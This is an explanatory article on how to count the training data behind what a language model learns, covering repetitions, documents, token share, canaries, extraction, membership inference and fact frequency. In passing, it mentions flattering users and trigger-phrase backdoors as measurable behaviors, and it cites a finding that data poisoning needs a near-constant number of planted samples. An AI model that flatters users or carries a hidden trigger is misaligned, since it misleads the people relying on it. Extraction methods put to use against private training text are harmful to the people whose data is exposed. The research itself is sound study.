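# Units of exposure: how to count the training data behind what a language model learns

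## What is being counted, and why the choice matters

Researchers often want to know how much text a large language model needs to learn something, such as how many copies of a passage the training text must contain before the model can recite it, or how many web pages must mention a fact before the model can answer questions about it. Any answer requires a unit, which can be repetitions of the same text, documents that carry the content, the content's share of the corpus (all the training text), or an estimate of the content's effect on the model. These figures can differ by orders of magnitude for the same corpus, and changing the corpus can alter one figure without altering the others.

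### How training uses text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use "pretraining" to mean the long first stage of training, in which a model picks up knowledge of language and the world by predicting tokens in a very large corpus. One of their examples is a sentence about who wrote "A Room of One's Own". A model that reliably predicts "Virginia Woolf" at the end has learned something about books as well as about English. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a set of instructions with good responses.

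The loss measures how badly the model predicted the text, and is high where the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, averages the loss over its tokens, and computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change with small changes to each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers). It then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The learning rate is a multiplier that sets the size of the shift. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. In the worked example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps.

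Real runs are much longer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models whose training data is public. The 7-billion-parameter model made one pass through 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or roughly one and a half million steps. The learning rate climbed for the first 2,000 steps and later fell to a tenth of its peak. That single pass still repeated some documents, because the developers had put extra copies of them into the mix.

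### Documents, sequences and batches

A document is ordinarily a web page, an article, a book or a file of code, but training programs work on sequences of a fixed length. To make these sequences, developers usually join documents end to end, often with a marker token at each boundary, and cut the resulting stream every few thousand tokens.

*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, joined and cut into sequences of 8. The cuts split three of the documents, although only the longest was too long to fit in one sequence. In another example, a page names a conference, ICML 2024, but is cut before it gives the venue in Vienna. A count of documents would include that page as stating where the conference took place, but no training sequence states it. The paper proposes a packing method that avoids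 unnecessary cuts. Olmo 3's developers adopted it for a late stage of training on long texts and kept the join-and-cut procedure for all earlier training.

Long documents, by contrast, are split across sequences. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) counts 35 fragments of *Moby-Dick* at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens. Such splitting is normal. Freeburg calculates that four recent model families, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, consumed over 95% of their pretraining tokens in sequences of that length or shorter. Short documents share a sequence with unrelated documents, and DeepSeek-V3's developers did not block the model from using one document's tokens to predict those of the next.

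A training step averages the loss over tokens, not documents. A 500-token page contributes 500 loss terms, and a novel contributes a few hundred thousand, spread over whichever batches its fragments land in. Tokens, however, are not independent pieces of evidence. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) considers a sequence that repeats one symbol 64 times. The sequence supplies 64 loss terms, but in the simple linear model tested, all were copies of a single gradient contribution.

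### The units

An exposure occurs each time a training step uses text carrying the content in question. A unit of exposure is the quantity a researcher chooses to measure how much of some content a model was trained on. Four units are in common use, and a fifth, the distinct-text count, is needed to distinguish two of them.

The *repetition count* is how many times training used the same text, word for word. In practice, this count is fragile. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up sentences from famous novels in an index that returns the exact number of times a string occurs in a public corpus. He treats the result as a minimum, since a reprint with a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is a different string and isn't counted. A search for a 140-word paragraph typically returns zero, even when the corpus certainly holds many copies of the novel, so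 he used sentences of 10 to 16 words.

The *document count* is the number of training documents that carry the content, whatever their wording. This count requires a definition of "carry", since a search for a name will miss paraphrases and catch pages that mention the name only in passing. The *distinct-text count* is the number of differently worded documents that carry the content, with copies counted once. It depends heavily on how alike two texts must be to count as copies. When Ettinger and colleagues cleaned their web data, removing exact copies reduced it from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies as well reduced it to 9.8 billion.

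The *token share* is the number of tokens in the relevant documents divided by the total number of tokens trained on. A dataset's *mixing ratio* is the share of the training mixture that developers assign to it in advance. Token share and document count can rank the same material in opposite orders. In the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, scientific PDFs make up 13.6% of the tokens but only about 2% of the documents, while code files make up 6.9% of the tokens but nearly 14% of the documents.

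*Gradient influence* uses gradients to estimate how much a training example changed the model's loss or output on a chosen query. It stands in for the *counterfactual effect*, the difference between a model trained with certain data and one trained the same way without it. Measuring that difference directly requires retraining the model, which is rarely affordable at full scale.

### One claim, counted every way

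In an invented example, the claim that a certain bridge opened in 1931 appears in 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each. These documents are 20 copies each of 50 distinct texts. One developer makes a single pass through a corpus of 10 billion tokens that includes them. Another developer includes the same documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens.

| Unit | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
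| Document count | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repetition count (each text) | 20 | 20 |
| Distinct-text count | 50 | 50 |
| Token share, whole documents | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| Token share, only the 20 tokens that state the claim | 0.0002% | 0.00002% |
| Gradient influence | depends on the model and the query | depends on the model and the query |

The documents contain 500,000 tokens in total, which gives the fourth row. But most of a 500-token page about a bridge is not about its opening date. If only the 20 tokens that state the claim count, the total is 20,000 tokens and the share falls by a factor of 25. Either count is defensible, because the other 480 tokens may help the model connect the date to the right bridge, or they may be unrelated text such as a recipe and a cookie notice. The largest token share in the table is 250 times the smallest, although both are calculated from the same 1,000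 documents.

The last row has no number because it can't be found by counting. A researcher would have to pick a query, such as "When did the bridge open?", and estimate how far training on each document shifted the model's answer. These estimates may differ even between copies of the same text. The first copy might lower the loss on that question by 0.01 and the twentieth by 0.001, although each adds one to the repetition count.

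Small changes in procedure affect the figures differently. A second pass through the corpus doubles the exposures to 2,000 and the repetition count to 40, but leaves the token share unchanged because numerator and denominator both double. Removing exact copies before training would reduce the 1,000 documents to 50, so a count taken from the raw web crawl could be off by a factor of 20. A developer who gave these documents a mixing ratio of 1% in the smaller run would need 100 million tokens from a set of half a million, so training would have to go through the set 200 times.

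It also helps to look at the example one batch at a time. With batches of 4 million tokens the smaller corpus takes 2,500 steps and the larger one 25,000. One of the 1,000 documents turns up about every two or three steps in the first run and about every 25 steps in the second. When it does turn up, it fills the same 500 places out of 4 million. Adding other training data while the number of relevant examples stays fixed, which researchers call dilution, therefore does not make a single exposure a smaller part of its own batch. It puts more unrelated training between one exposure and the next. (Larger runs often do use larger batches, though. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model used 8 million tokens, and there the document's part in the average halves.)

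### What counts as having learned it

All of these units describe what went into training. What came out is a separate matter, and there are several ways of measuring it.

The easiest measure to compute is the loss on the text itself, which shows whether the passage became easier to predict. But some passages were easy to begin with. Nik Khah tested whether a 1-billion-parameter model's loss could tell real sentences from controls, most of them real sentences with one word changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Sentences with 1 to 9 copies in the corpus scored 0.66, and sentences with 100 to 999 copies scored 0.57. The difference is within the noise, and it gives no sign that loss tracks the count over that range. A stricter measure is word-for-word extraction, in which the tester supplies the opening of a training text and checks whether the model produces the rest exactly.

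Neither shows that the model can use the information in the text. For that, testers ask reworded questions and score the answers. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built a dataset that separates these outcomes. They generated documents about invented events in several styles, from news articles to blog posts, along with structured fact sheets about the same events. They then continued training existing models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. Training on the fact sheets gave the best result by loss, which fell close to zero on those sheets, but the smallest gain on multiple-choice questions about the events. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because there were fewer than 70 fact sheets in training, and at a fixed 5% of the mixture they were repeated much more often than the other documents.

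Even when every test is a question, the result depends on which question the tester asks. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated statement of a fact did worse than models trained on varied examples when a question required applying the fact or combining it with another. There is also no obvious point at which a fact becomes learned. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses no threshold and plots correct recall against the number of times the fact appeared in pretraining, which seems the better practice.

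For dispositions, the natural outcome is the rate of a behavior, such as the fraction of trials in which the model flatters the user, refuses, or produces gibberish after a trigger phrase. The last outcome is retention, which is how much of a learned change remains after further training on other data. Retention requires at least two measurements, and it can differ from all the other outcomes, since a model that recites a passage perfectly today may be unable to recite it after training on another billion tokens.

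The word "exposure" can mislead here because researchers also use it in other senses. To measure memorization, they insert canaries, which are artificial texts such as a made-up card number, into the training data a known number of times. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave the name exposure to a score for how highly the trained model ranks the canary among possible alternatives. Because that score is an outcome of training, "exposure rises with repetition" is an experimental finding in their vocabulary, whereas in the sense defined above it would be almost true by definition. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does use the word for an amount of data, but defines that amount as the logarithm of how often certain terms occur in a corpus. The paper calls this a coarse proxy because common English words inflate it.

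### The test for a good unit

If two training sets have the same value in a good unit, training on them should produce the same amount of learning, across corpus sizes, model sizes and kinds of content. The measure of learning has to be chosen first, because a unit could meet this standard when models are tested on reciting text but not when they are tested on answering questions.

*Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) describes training a small model called BabyBERTa on a word-order rule. The model scored about as well with 4,000 example sentences repeated ten times as with 10,000 sentences repeated four times, and both come to 40,000 exposures. With the same 4,000 sentences repeated only four times, it learned nothing. The total number of exposures therefore passes the test and the number of distinct sentences fails it, at least for one rule in one very small model.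 The mixing ratio fails in the experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, where every version of the fictional data got the same 5% share but the answers improved by different amounts. Corpus size is the harder case. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is evidence for counting documents rather than their share of the training data, at least for one planted behavior.

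A unit can trivially predict what a model learned if it measures the learning itself. The counterfactual effect comes close to this, and nobody can know it until training is over. Gradient influence has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it needs at least one trained model and a choice of query. Counts and shares are available before training starts, when a developer deciding what to include would want them, but they omit things that clearly affect learning. The 1,000 documents about the bridge could all arrive while the learning rate is at its peak, or all in the last steps, when it is a tenth of that, and every count and share in the table would be the same.

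## How often the same text was repeated

Most research on memorization counts copies of a text, which suits the subject because memorization concerns a particular string of words that either occurs in the training data or doesn't. Naturally occurring copies make it hard to isolate the effect of repetition. A text that appears 1,000 times on the web is usually a software license, a cookie notice or a famous speech, and it also differs in many other ways from a text that appears once. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding texts to the training data themselves.

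### Canaries

The standard way to do this comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) in *The Secret Sharer*. They start with a sentence that has a gap in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine blank digits. They fill the gap at random to make a canary, which is one of a billion equally likely candidates. They add the canary to the training data a chosen number of times and train the model as usual. Then they compute the model's loss on every candidate and sort the candidates from most to least probable. The canary's position in this list is its rank.

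Ranking matters because some text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. A canary is ranked against candidates that differ from it only in the random part, so a model that never trained on it should be no more likely to give it a low loss than any other candidate.

The canary exposure score converts the rank into bits:

score = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

With a billion candidates the first term is about 29.9. A canary in first place scores the full 29.9, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. In 1,000th place it would score about 19.9, in the middle of the list 1, and in last place 0. Each extra point means that the rank has halved. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments the canary 281265017 came first, and the runner-up differed from it by a single digit. The model gave the canary about 15 times the probability of that runner-up. (Scoring a billion candidates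 is expensive, so in practice they score a sample and fit a curve to estimate the rank.)

A canary can rank first even if the model wouldn't produce it when prompted. In the same experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary began with 2. The score can therefore detect memorization that a simple extraction test would miss.

The number of copies needed varied greatly between models. Four copies among 100,000 sentence pairs were enough for complete memorization in an English–Vietnamese translation model. In Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, 10,000 copies raised the canary's score only to 10, which ranks it in roughly the top thousandth of candidates. The difference is partly because Smart Compose trained on about a billion sequences, while many of the other models made repeated passes through small datasets, so they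 trained on each inserted copy many times. The two doses are also much closer as shares of the data, at 1 sequence in 100,000 for Smart Compose and 4 in 100,000 for the translation model.

Memorization also depended on training settings. Carlini and colleagues trained many versions of one word-level model, each with five inserted copies of an eight-word canary. Some versions memorized the canary well enough for it to be extracted, while others of similar quality memorized it much less. A count of copies therefore means little without the training procedure.

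### Extraction from ordinary training text

The link between repetition and recall also holds for text that researchers did not plant in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found in three families of models that examples repeated more often were more likely to be extractable. In the same year, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel reported that duplication in web data follows a power law, with a small part of the text repeated very many times. Early studies also found some memorization of text with little or no duplication, but they counted only exact matches as duplicates, as *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) points out.

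Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* that memorization rose with the logarithm of the repetition count. On such a curve, going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much memorization as going from 1 to 10. They gave Pythia 1B and Amber 7B the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and generated the next 64, always taking the most probable token. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the real continuation into the model's version, because an exact-match test would fail a continuation with one wrong token.

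Duan and colleagues also found that simpler sequences, meaning those a compression program could shrink further, needed fewer repeats. This is a problem for any curve based on natural duplicates, because text that people copy thousands of times tends to be formulaic.

### What each further copy does

An experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model with public training data, gives a much cleaner measurement. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty. From each pair, they randomly chose one document to replace some ordinary text in the training stream and left the other out. The rest of the stream was identical to that of the original run, so the model released from that run could serve as a control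 trained without the documents.

For each document, they computed how much more probable it was under the new model than under the twin, and subtracted the same figure for its held-out partner. Without that subtraction, they would have greatly overstated the effect of including a document. Scientific papers from the arXiv repository that were kept out of training still gained 0.042 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), presumably because the new model had trained on thousands of other arXiv papers. Including a paper once in training added only another 0.023.

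Most documents appeared in the training data once, but some arXiv papers appeared up to 32 times. The last column of the table gives the proportion of included papers that a test could identify while wrongly flagging 1% of the excluded ones.

| Copies | Average effect, nats per token | Effect divided by copies | Papers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 14% |
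| 4 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 0.020 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.328 | 0.021 | – |
| 32 | 0.726 | 0.023 | – |

The values in the third column are nearly constant. Banaei and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.00 (95% interval 0.96 to 1.04), so over this range each further copy had about the same effect as the first. At 32 copies, the typical token in the paper had become about twice as probable. This is close to ideal for a unit of exposure, although the evidence comes from one model in one stage of training, with about 100 pairs for most levels and 40 for the highest.

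Identifying individual papers was harder than the averages suggest. Between one copy and eight, the average effect grew about sevenfold. But the papers also grew more unlike one another in how much they gained, so the ratio of the average to the spread rose less than fourfold, from 0.61 to 2.21. That ratio governs how well a test can separate included papers from excluded ones. (The 79% is a rough figure, since at eight copies a single excluded paper set the threshold.)

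Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, varied both the kind of text and the number of times it was repeated. They trained OLMo 2 1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments within that single run. In one experiment, they appended canaries to short synthetic conversations. A canary consisted of random tokens, a rare token, or tokens to which an existing model gave very low probability. Each canary was 1, 8 or 32 tokens long, and each conversation, including its canary, appeared in the training data 1, 4 or 16 times. There were 4,000 conversations for each combination.

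This experiment measured how well an attacker could tell the conversations used in training from unused ones. The attacker did best with rare-token canaries, especially longer ones, and had some success with them even at one and four repetitions. The other types of canary produced a clear signal only at 16 repetitions. For the rare-token canary, going from one repetition to 16 doubled the measured risk. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the same increase multiplied the average effect on loss by 14.

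Bordt and Pawelczyk used only nine rare tokens, one for each combination of length and repetition. Even where each conversation appeared only once, the model saw the same rare token at the end of at least 4,000 different conversations. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the advantage of rare tokens comes from their rarity and how much from this extra repetition.

Another experiment in the same run used benchmark questions with their correct answers. Four copies of a question raised the model's accuracy on it by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19, so 36 times as many copies produced about 19 times the gain. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the model would have got some questions right anyway.

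### Why loss and recall rise differently

Loss can fall steadily while extraction rises logarithmically, or while extraction hardly rises and then jumps. To reproduce a passage, a model has to get every token right, so the probabilities multiply. If the passage is 50 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 10%, the chance of sampling the whole passage is 1 in 10⁵⁰. At 90% per token it is about 1 in 200, and at 99% about 3 in 5.

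Raising the per-token probability from 10% to 90% lowers the loss by 2.2 nats per token, while raising it from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by less than 0.1. If every copy lowered the loss by 0.02 nats, the passage would still be practically impossible to extract after 110 copies, and five more would make extraction likely. Real loss can't keep falling at a constant rate, because it can't go below zero, and the last part would probably take more than five copies. But an experimenter who tested only for word-for-word recall would still detect nothing until most of the learning had happened.

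The threshold is sharper when the tester always takes the most probable token. A token then counts as correct as soon as it becomes more probable than every alternative, and one wrong token out of 50 is enough to prevent an exact match. A license that resembles a hundred other licenses starts much closer to its threshold than a table of part numbers does.

The extraction rate for a whole corpus is the fraction of passages that have passed their own thresholds. If those thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one copy to several thousand, the extraction rate will rise with the logarithm of the number of copies, even though each passage becomes extractable abruptly. Neither Banaei and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues tested this explanation, but it follows from how the two outcomes are defined, so a logarithmic extraction curve is not evidence that the model learns less from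 later copies.

### What counts as the same text

Bordt and Pawelczyk showed that counting only word-for-word copies can be very misleading. They found 1,000 sequences for which the original OLMo 2 1B, given the first 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. They then removed every training sequence that contained one of these word for word and trained their own model on the rest. It still completed 74.4% of the 1,000 sequences exactly, even though their repetition count was now zero. Many of the sequences were software licenses and other boilerplate, which circulates in a lot of slightly different versions.

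Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted artificial 100-token sequences in a collection of books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They then scored how well the model's loss separated planted sequences from unused ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The score was 0.59 with a single copy and 0.90 with ten exact copies. With one original and nine versions that each had 4 tokens changed, it was 0.87, so the altered versions raised the score almost as much as exact copies did.

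In a larger follow-up, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) worked out how many exact copies would have produced the same memorization as a set of altered ones, and expressed each altered copy as a fraction of an exact copy. The abstract's figure of "as much as 0.8" applies to light edits. Inserting one random token between blocks of 20 gave 0.83 in one model. Replacing 10 of the 100 tokens gave 0.60 to 0.65, and replacing half of them gave 0.13 to 0.19. Replacements that preserved the meaning gave only slightly higher fractions than replacements that didn't, so memorization depended mainly on the overlap in tokens.

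In a real corpus, these fractions can add up to more than the exact copies. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, and found that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 versions within ten token edits. If each version counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, the effective count would rise from 1,000 to 2,800. This is a rough estimate, because the 0.6 figure comes from small experiments with planted text and may not hold for thousands of copies. Still, it casts doubt on the exact counts plotted on the horizontal axis of the older extraction curves. In the Pile, which much of the early work relied on, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences had at least one further version with no more than four tokens replaced, so an exact count understates repetition by a different amount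 for each text.

Even the file format matters. In one part of the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues trained on text extracted from the LaTeX source of scientific papers, then scored text extracted from PDFs of the same papers. The effect on the PDF version was 0.35 times the effect on the LaTeX version, with a wide interval from 0.10 to 0.53.

The opposite mistake is to treat near-copies as fully interchangeable. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 128 versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on different mixtures of news articles. For each article, the training data could include the article itself, its near-copies (such as syndicated versions), both, or neither. They calibrated a detector to raise a false alarm 1% of the time when neither was present. When only the near-copies were present, the detector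 flagged 99.7% of the missing articles as training data.

Ordinary cleaning did not solve this problem. After the researchers removed near-copies above 80% similarity and retrained, the remaining near-copies still triggered false alarms for 92% to 99% of articles, against an intended 5%. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the originals triggered false alarms for only 10%. This agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding that memorization depends on shared tokens. However, in a separate test with heavier fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues found that paraphrases also shifted the model's scores.

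When near-copies were already in the training data, adding the exact article was still detectable, at 0.75 on the same scale from chance to perfect. To see whether this depended on the training task, Liu and colleagues trained one small model, GPT-2, on the same news texts either to classify them or to predict their next tokens. With related versions present, the exact text was almost undetectable in the classifier (0.53) but perfectly detectable in the language model (1.00). In language modeling, near-copies and exact copies therefore both add to memorization. A count that weights each variant by its similarity should work better than one that scores every variant as 0 or 1, though the right weights would have to come from experiments like these.

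### What one copy adds to the others

One measure of memorization actually falls as duplicates accumulate. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the counterfactual memorization of a document as its counterfactual effect on the model's accuracy on that same document:

memorization of a document = average accuracy on it when training included it − average accuracy on it when training left it out

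Accuracy here is the fraction of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. To estimate the averages, the researchers trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the researchers used the same 400 models to score every document. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65. Automatically generated notices about stock options, which differ mainly in the company name and the prices, scored about 0.04.

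About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the correlation between counterfactual memorization and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. The correlation is negative because the models in the second average, which did not train on the article, may still have trained on its near-duplicates. Each model trained on a random quarter of the articles, so it had a 25% chance of training on any particular near-duplicate. The chance of training on at least one is 76% with five near-duplicates and 94% with ten. With that many near-duplicates, most of the models that lack the article have trained on something almost identical, so they predict it nearly as well as the models that trained on it.

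Zhang and colleagues contrast this with extraction studies, which look for training text in a model's output and reliably find more memorization of texts with more copies. An extraction study compares a text with many copies to a text with few, while counterfactual memorization measures what a single document adds to a corpus that may already contain near-copies of it. A company worried about its model reciting a license would want an extraction study. Someone asking whether removing one web page will protect a phone number would want to measure counterfactual memorization.

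The most likely reason for the discrepancy is the amount of training. The difference in comparison doesn't fully explain it, because if every copy has the same effect, as it nearly did in the OLMo 2 experiment, then removing one should have the same effect whether 31 others remain or none. Zhang and colleagues made 60 passes through each small dataset, so a model saw each document 60 times, plus another 60 for every near-duplicate. Accuracy on a document can't exceed 100%, so after that many exposures an extra copy may have little left to improve. The papers in the OLMo 2 experiment had at most 32 exposures in a single pass through 50 billion tokens, and the loss on them was still falling at a steady rate.

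## How many documents mention a fact

The same fact can be worded in many ways. One page might state that Dante was born in Florence and another that the poet was a native of the city, so a search for copies of one sentence would miss most of the relevant text. Researchers who study facts in ordinary training data therefore count documents, usually including any that mention both the subject of the fact and the answer. This is a big shortcut, since a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying he was born there, but nobody can read trillions of tokens to check.

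### Making the count

The usual method comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). The paper ran an entity linker over several training corpora and a set of trivia questions, such as which city Dante was born in. An entity linker is a program that finds names in text and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine and produced a list of the documents that mention each entity. The count for the Dante question is the number of documents on both Dante's list and Florence's.

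Accuracy rose steadily with this count. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly with about 10 such documents and over 55% with about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. Counts of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, also correlated with accuracy. But they did not correlate with it among questions where the two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, which is a good reason to count pairs.

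A document that mentions both entities may not answer the question. Kandpal and colleagues checked one matched document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% contained enough information to give the answer, and another 27% contained something relevant. A reported count of 1,000 documents may therefore include only about 330 that state the fact. If that fraction is similar for rare and common facts, the error shifts the whole curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. This makes comparisons between facts safer than claims such as "a model needs 1,000 documents".

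### Documents, sequences and sentences

Suppose an article gives a chemist's name in its first sentence and her birthplace in its third, which refers to her as "she". A count of documents includes the article. So does a count of training sequences, unless the article is split between those two sentences. A count of sentences leaves it out, because no single sentence contains both her name and her birthplace.

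Counting by document and counting by training sequence give similar results. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked up about 10,000 names in the roughly 2 trillion tokens of training data for the OLMo models, and counted a pair only when both names fell in the same training sequence. Their counts had a correlation of 0.99 with whole-document counts, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.94. Whole documents therefore overstate the count by about 6%, which hardly matters when the counts for different facts vary by several orders of magnitude. The main advantage of counting sequences is that it gives a running total at any point in training.

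Merullo and colleagues also found a stronger correlation with counts of pairs than with counts of single names, but they measured a different outcome. They tested how well a simple linear formula could approximate the way the model gets from subject to answer, using a separate formula for each kind of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. The formula's success correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together, compared with 0.66 for subjects alone and 0.59 for answers alone.

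The method used to find names matters more than whether one counts documents or sequences. In the Wikipedia article on the quarterback Josh Allen, "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team" all refer to his football team, but "Buffalo" also refers to the city. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *LMEnt* to show what string searches get wrong. They labeled the mentions in all of English Wikipedia by combining its hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. Their index of these mentions found more correct passages than a string search for 66% to 80% of 1,000 test entities, depending on the search method. Adding alternative names made the string search worse. In a long list of results, only 27% of the passages found by a search that ignored capitalization and accepted aliases were correct, while the index stayed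 above 97%.

Gottesman and colleagues then trained models on the labeled text and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The number of passages containing both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than either entity's count or its Wikipedia page views, which researchers had often used as a stand-in. Among facts with over 1,000 such passages, those the model got right had a larger share of training steps that named both entities explicitly. Mentions by pronoun may therefore need to count for less than mentions by name, although this comparison is only observational.

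*From Data to Knowledge* uses the strictest rule, which requires both names, or known aliases of them, in one sentence. This rule still counts any sentence naming the Boeing 747 and Boeing as a statement that Boeing makes the plane, even though the sentence could be about an order or a crash. The paper uses the counts only to tell frequent facts from rare ones, and any of these rules will probably do for that. However, a published threshold means little unless the counting rule is stated with it.

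### The entity or the name

Entity linkers count mentions under all of a person's names together, on the assumption that a mention under one name helps the model answer a question that uses another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this with Wikipedia's redirect pages, which list alternative names, abbreviations and misspellings. The model Pythia-12B correctly answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when asked about Jack Back, his pseudonym. The reverse also happened when the model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, another name for the same man.

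The researchers counted all mentions of each entity and, separately, mentions under the exact name used in the question. These counts rise and fall together, so the researchers computed partial correlations, which measure how closely accuracy follows one count after controlling for the other. For Pythia-12B, on questions that used the standard name, accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.148 with the total count and −0.009 with the exact-name count. All ten models with public training data showed a similar pattern, so mentions under other names appear to help.

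For alternative names, the count for the particular name and the total over all names usually both mattered. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the count for the particular name was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.114 against 0.065 for the total. A total over all names is therefore the right count for "David Guetta" but not enough for "Jack Back". These correlations are weak and come from a small part of the data. The analysis had to drop names with a count of zero, because a zero might only mean that the linker had failed. In the corpus used to train Pythia, this left 4,284 of 30,560 combinations of a fact and a name.

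### Why frequent facts might be easier anyway

Strong correlations in this field mostly describe groups of facts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, counted documents for 1,197 facts in 12 languages and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of the count and the probability that OLMo-7B would recall a fact. Predicting whether the model would recall an individual fact was much harder. For English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, which correctly sorted 82% of the facts into recalled and not recalled. But the model recalled about 80% of them, so labeling every fact as recalled would have been almost as accurate.

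Frequent facts also appear in more varied wording than rare ones, and more of the surrounding text supports them. Kandpal and colleagues compared counts for the same questions across five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. When a developer keeps its training data secret, researchers can therefore use another corpus instead. The similarity also makes the count hard to separate from how well known a fact is in general.

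To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, researchers gave people the questions along with the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions about rare facts. This shows that rare facts are no harder to look up, but a model without the text may still find common answers easier to guess.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models, when asked early in training whether France or Brazil is larger, for example, tended to choose whichever country the training text had mentioned more often. This often gives the right answer, because larger countries get more mentions (correlation 0.62 on logarithmic scales). The tendency became much weaker when the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, so the frequencies were causing it. Even late in training, the models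 were more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent one. Some of the accuracy that researchers attribute to knowledge of frequent facts could come from the same tendency.

A pair count also ignores the order in which a question names the two entities. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that accepts that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but rejects the same statement with the names reversed. Both statements have the same pair count because the same documents mention both men. Across four symmetric relations, including marriage and shared borders, OLMo 2 models recognized a fact more often when the famous entity came first. The difference was not significant when both entities were common. The study counted names by string matching, which has the problems described above, but it compared entities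 with over 100,000 mentions to much rarer ones, so moderate counting errors are unlikely to explain the result.

Finally, models recall some facts that have no matches at all. The curve that *From Data to Knowledge* fitted to its results is

accuracy = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + count)^α

where α is higher for models that learn more from each mention. At a count of zero, this gives an accuracy of 12% for every model. The test is multiple choice with an average of about 32 options, so blind guessing would succeed only a few percent of the time. The paper suggests that the simple matching rule missed some statements of these facts, and that models made educated guesses from related ones.

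The formula also fits badly at the other end. With the best model's α of 0.120, it predicts 34% accuracy at 10 matches, 49% at 100 and 62% at 1,000. That model actually got 85% right on facts with at least 1,024 matches, a level the curve wouldn't reach until about three million matches. The formula may just be the wrong curve, but the same gap would also appear if frequent facts were easier for other reasons.

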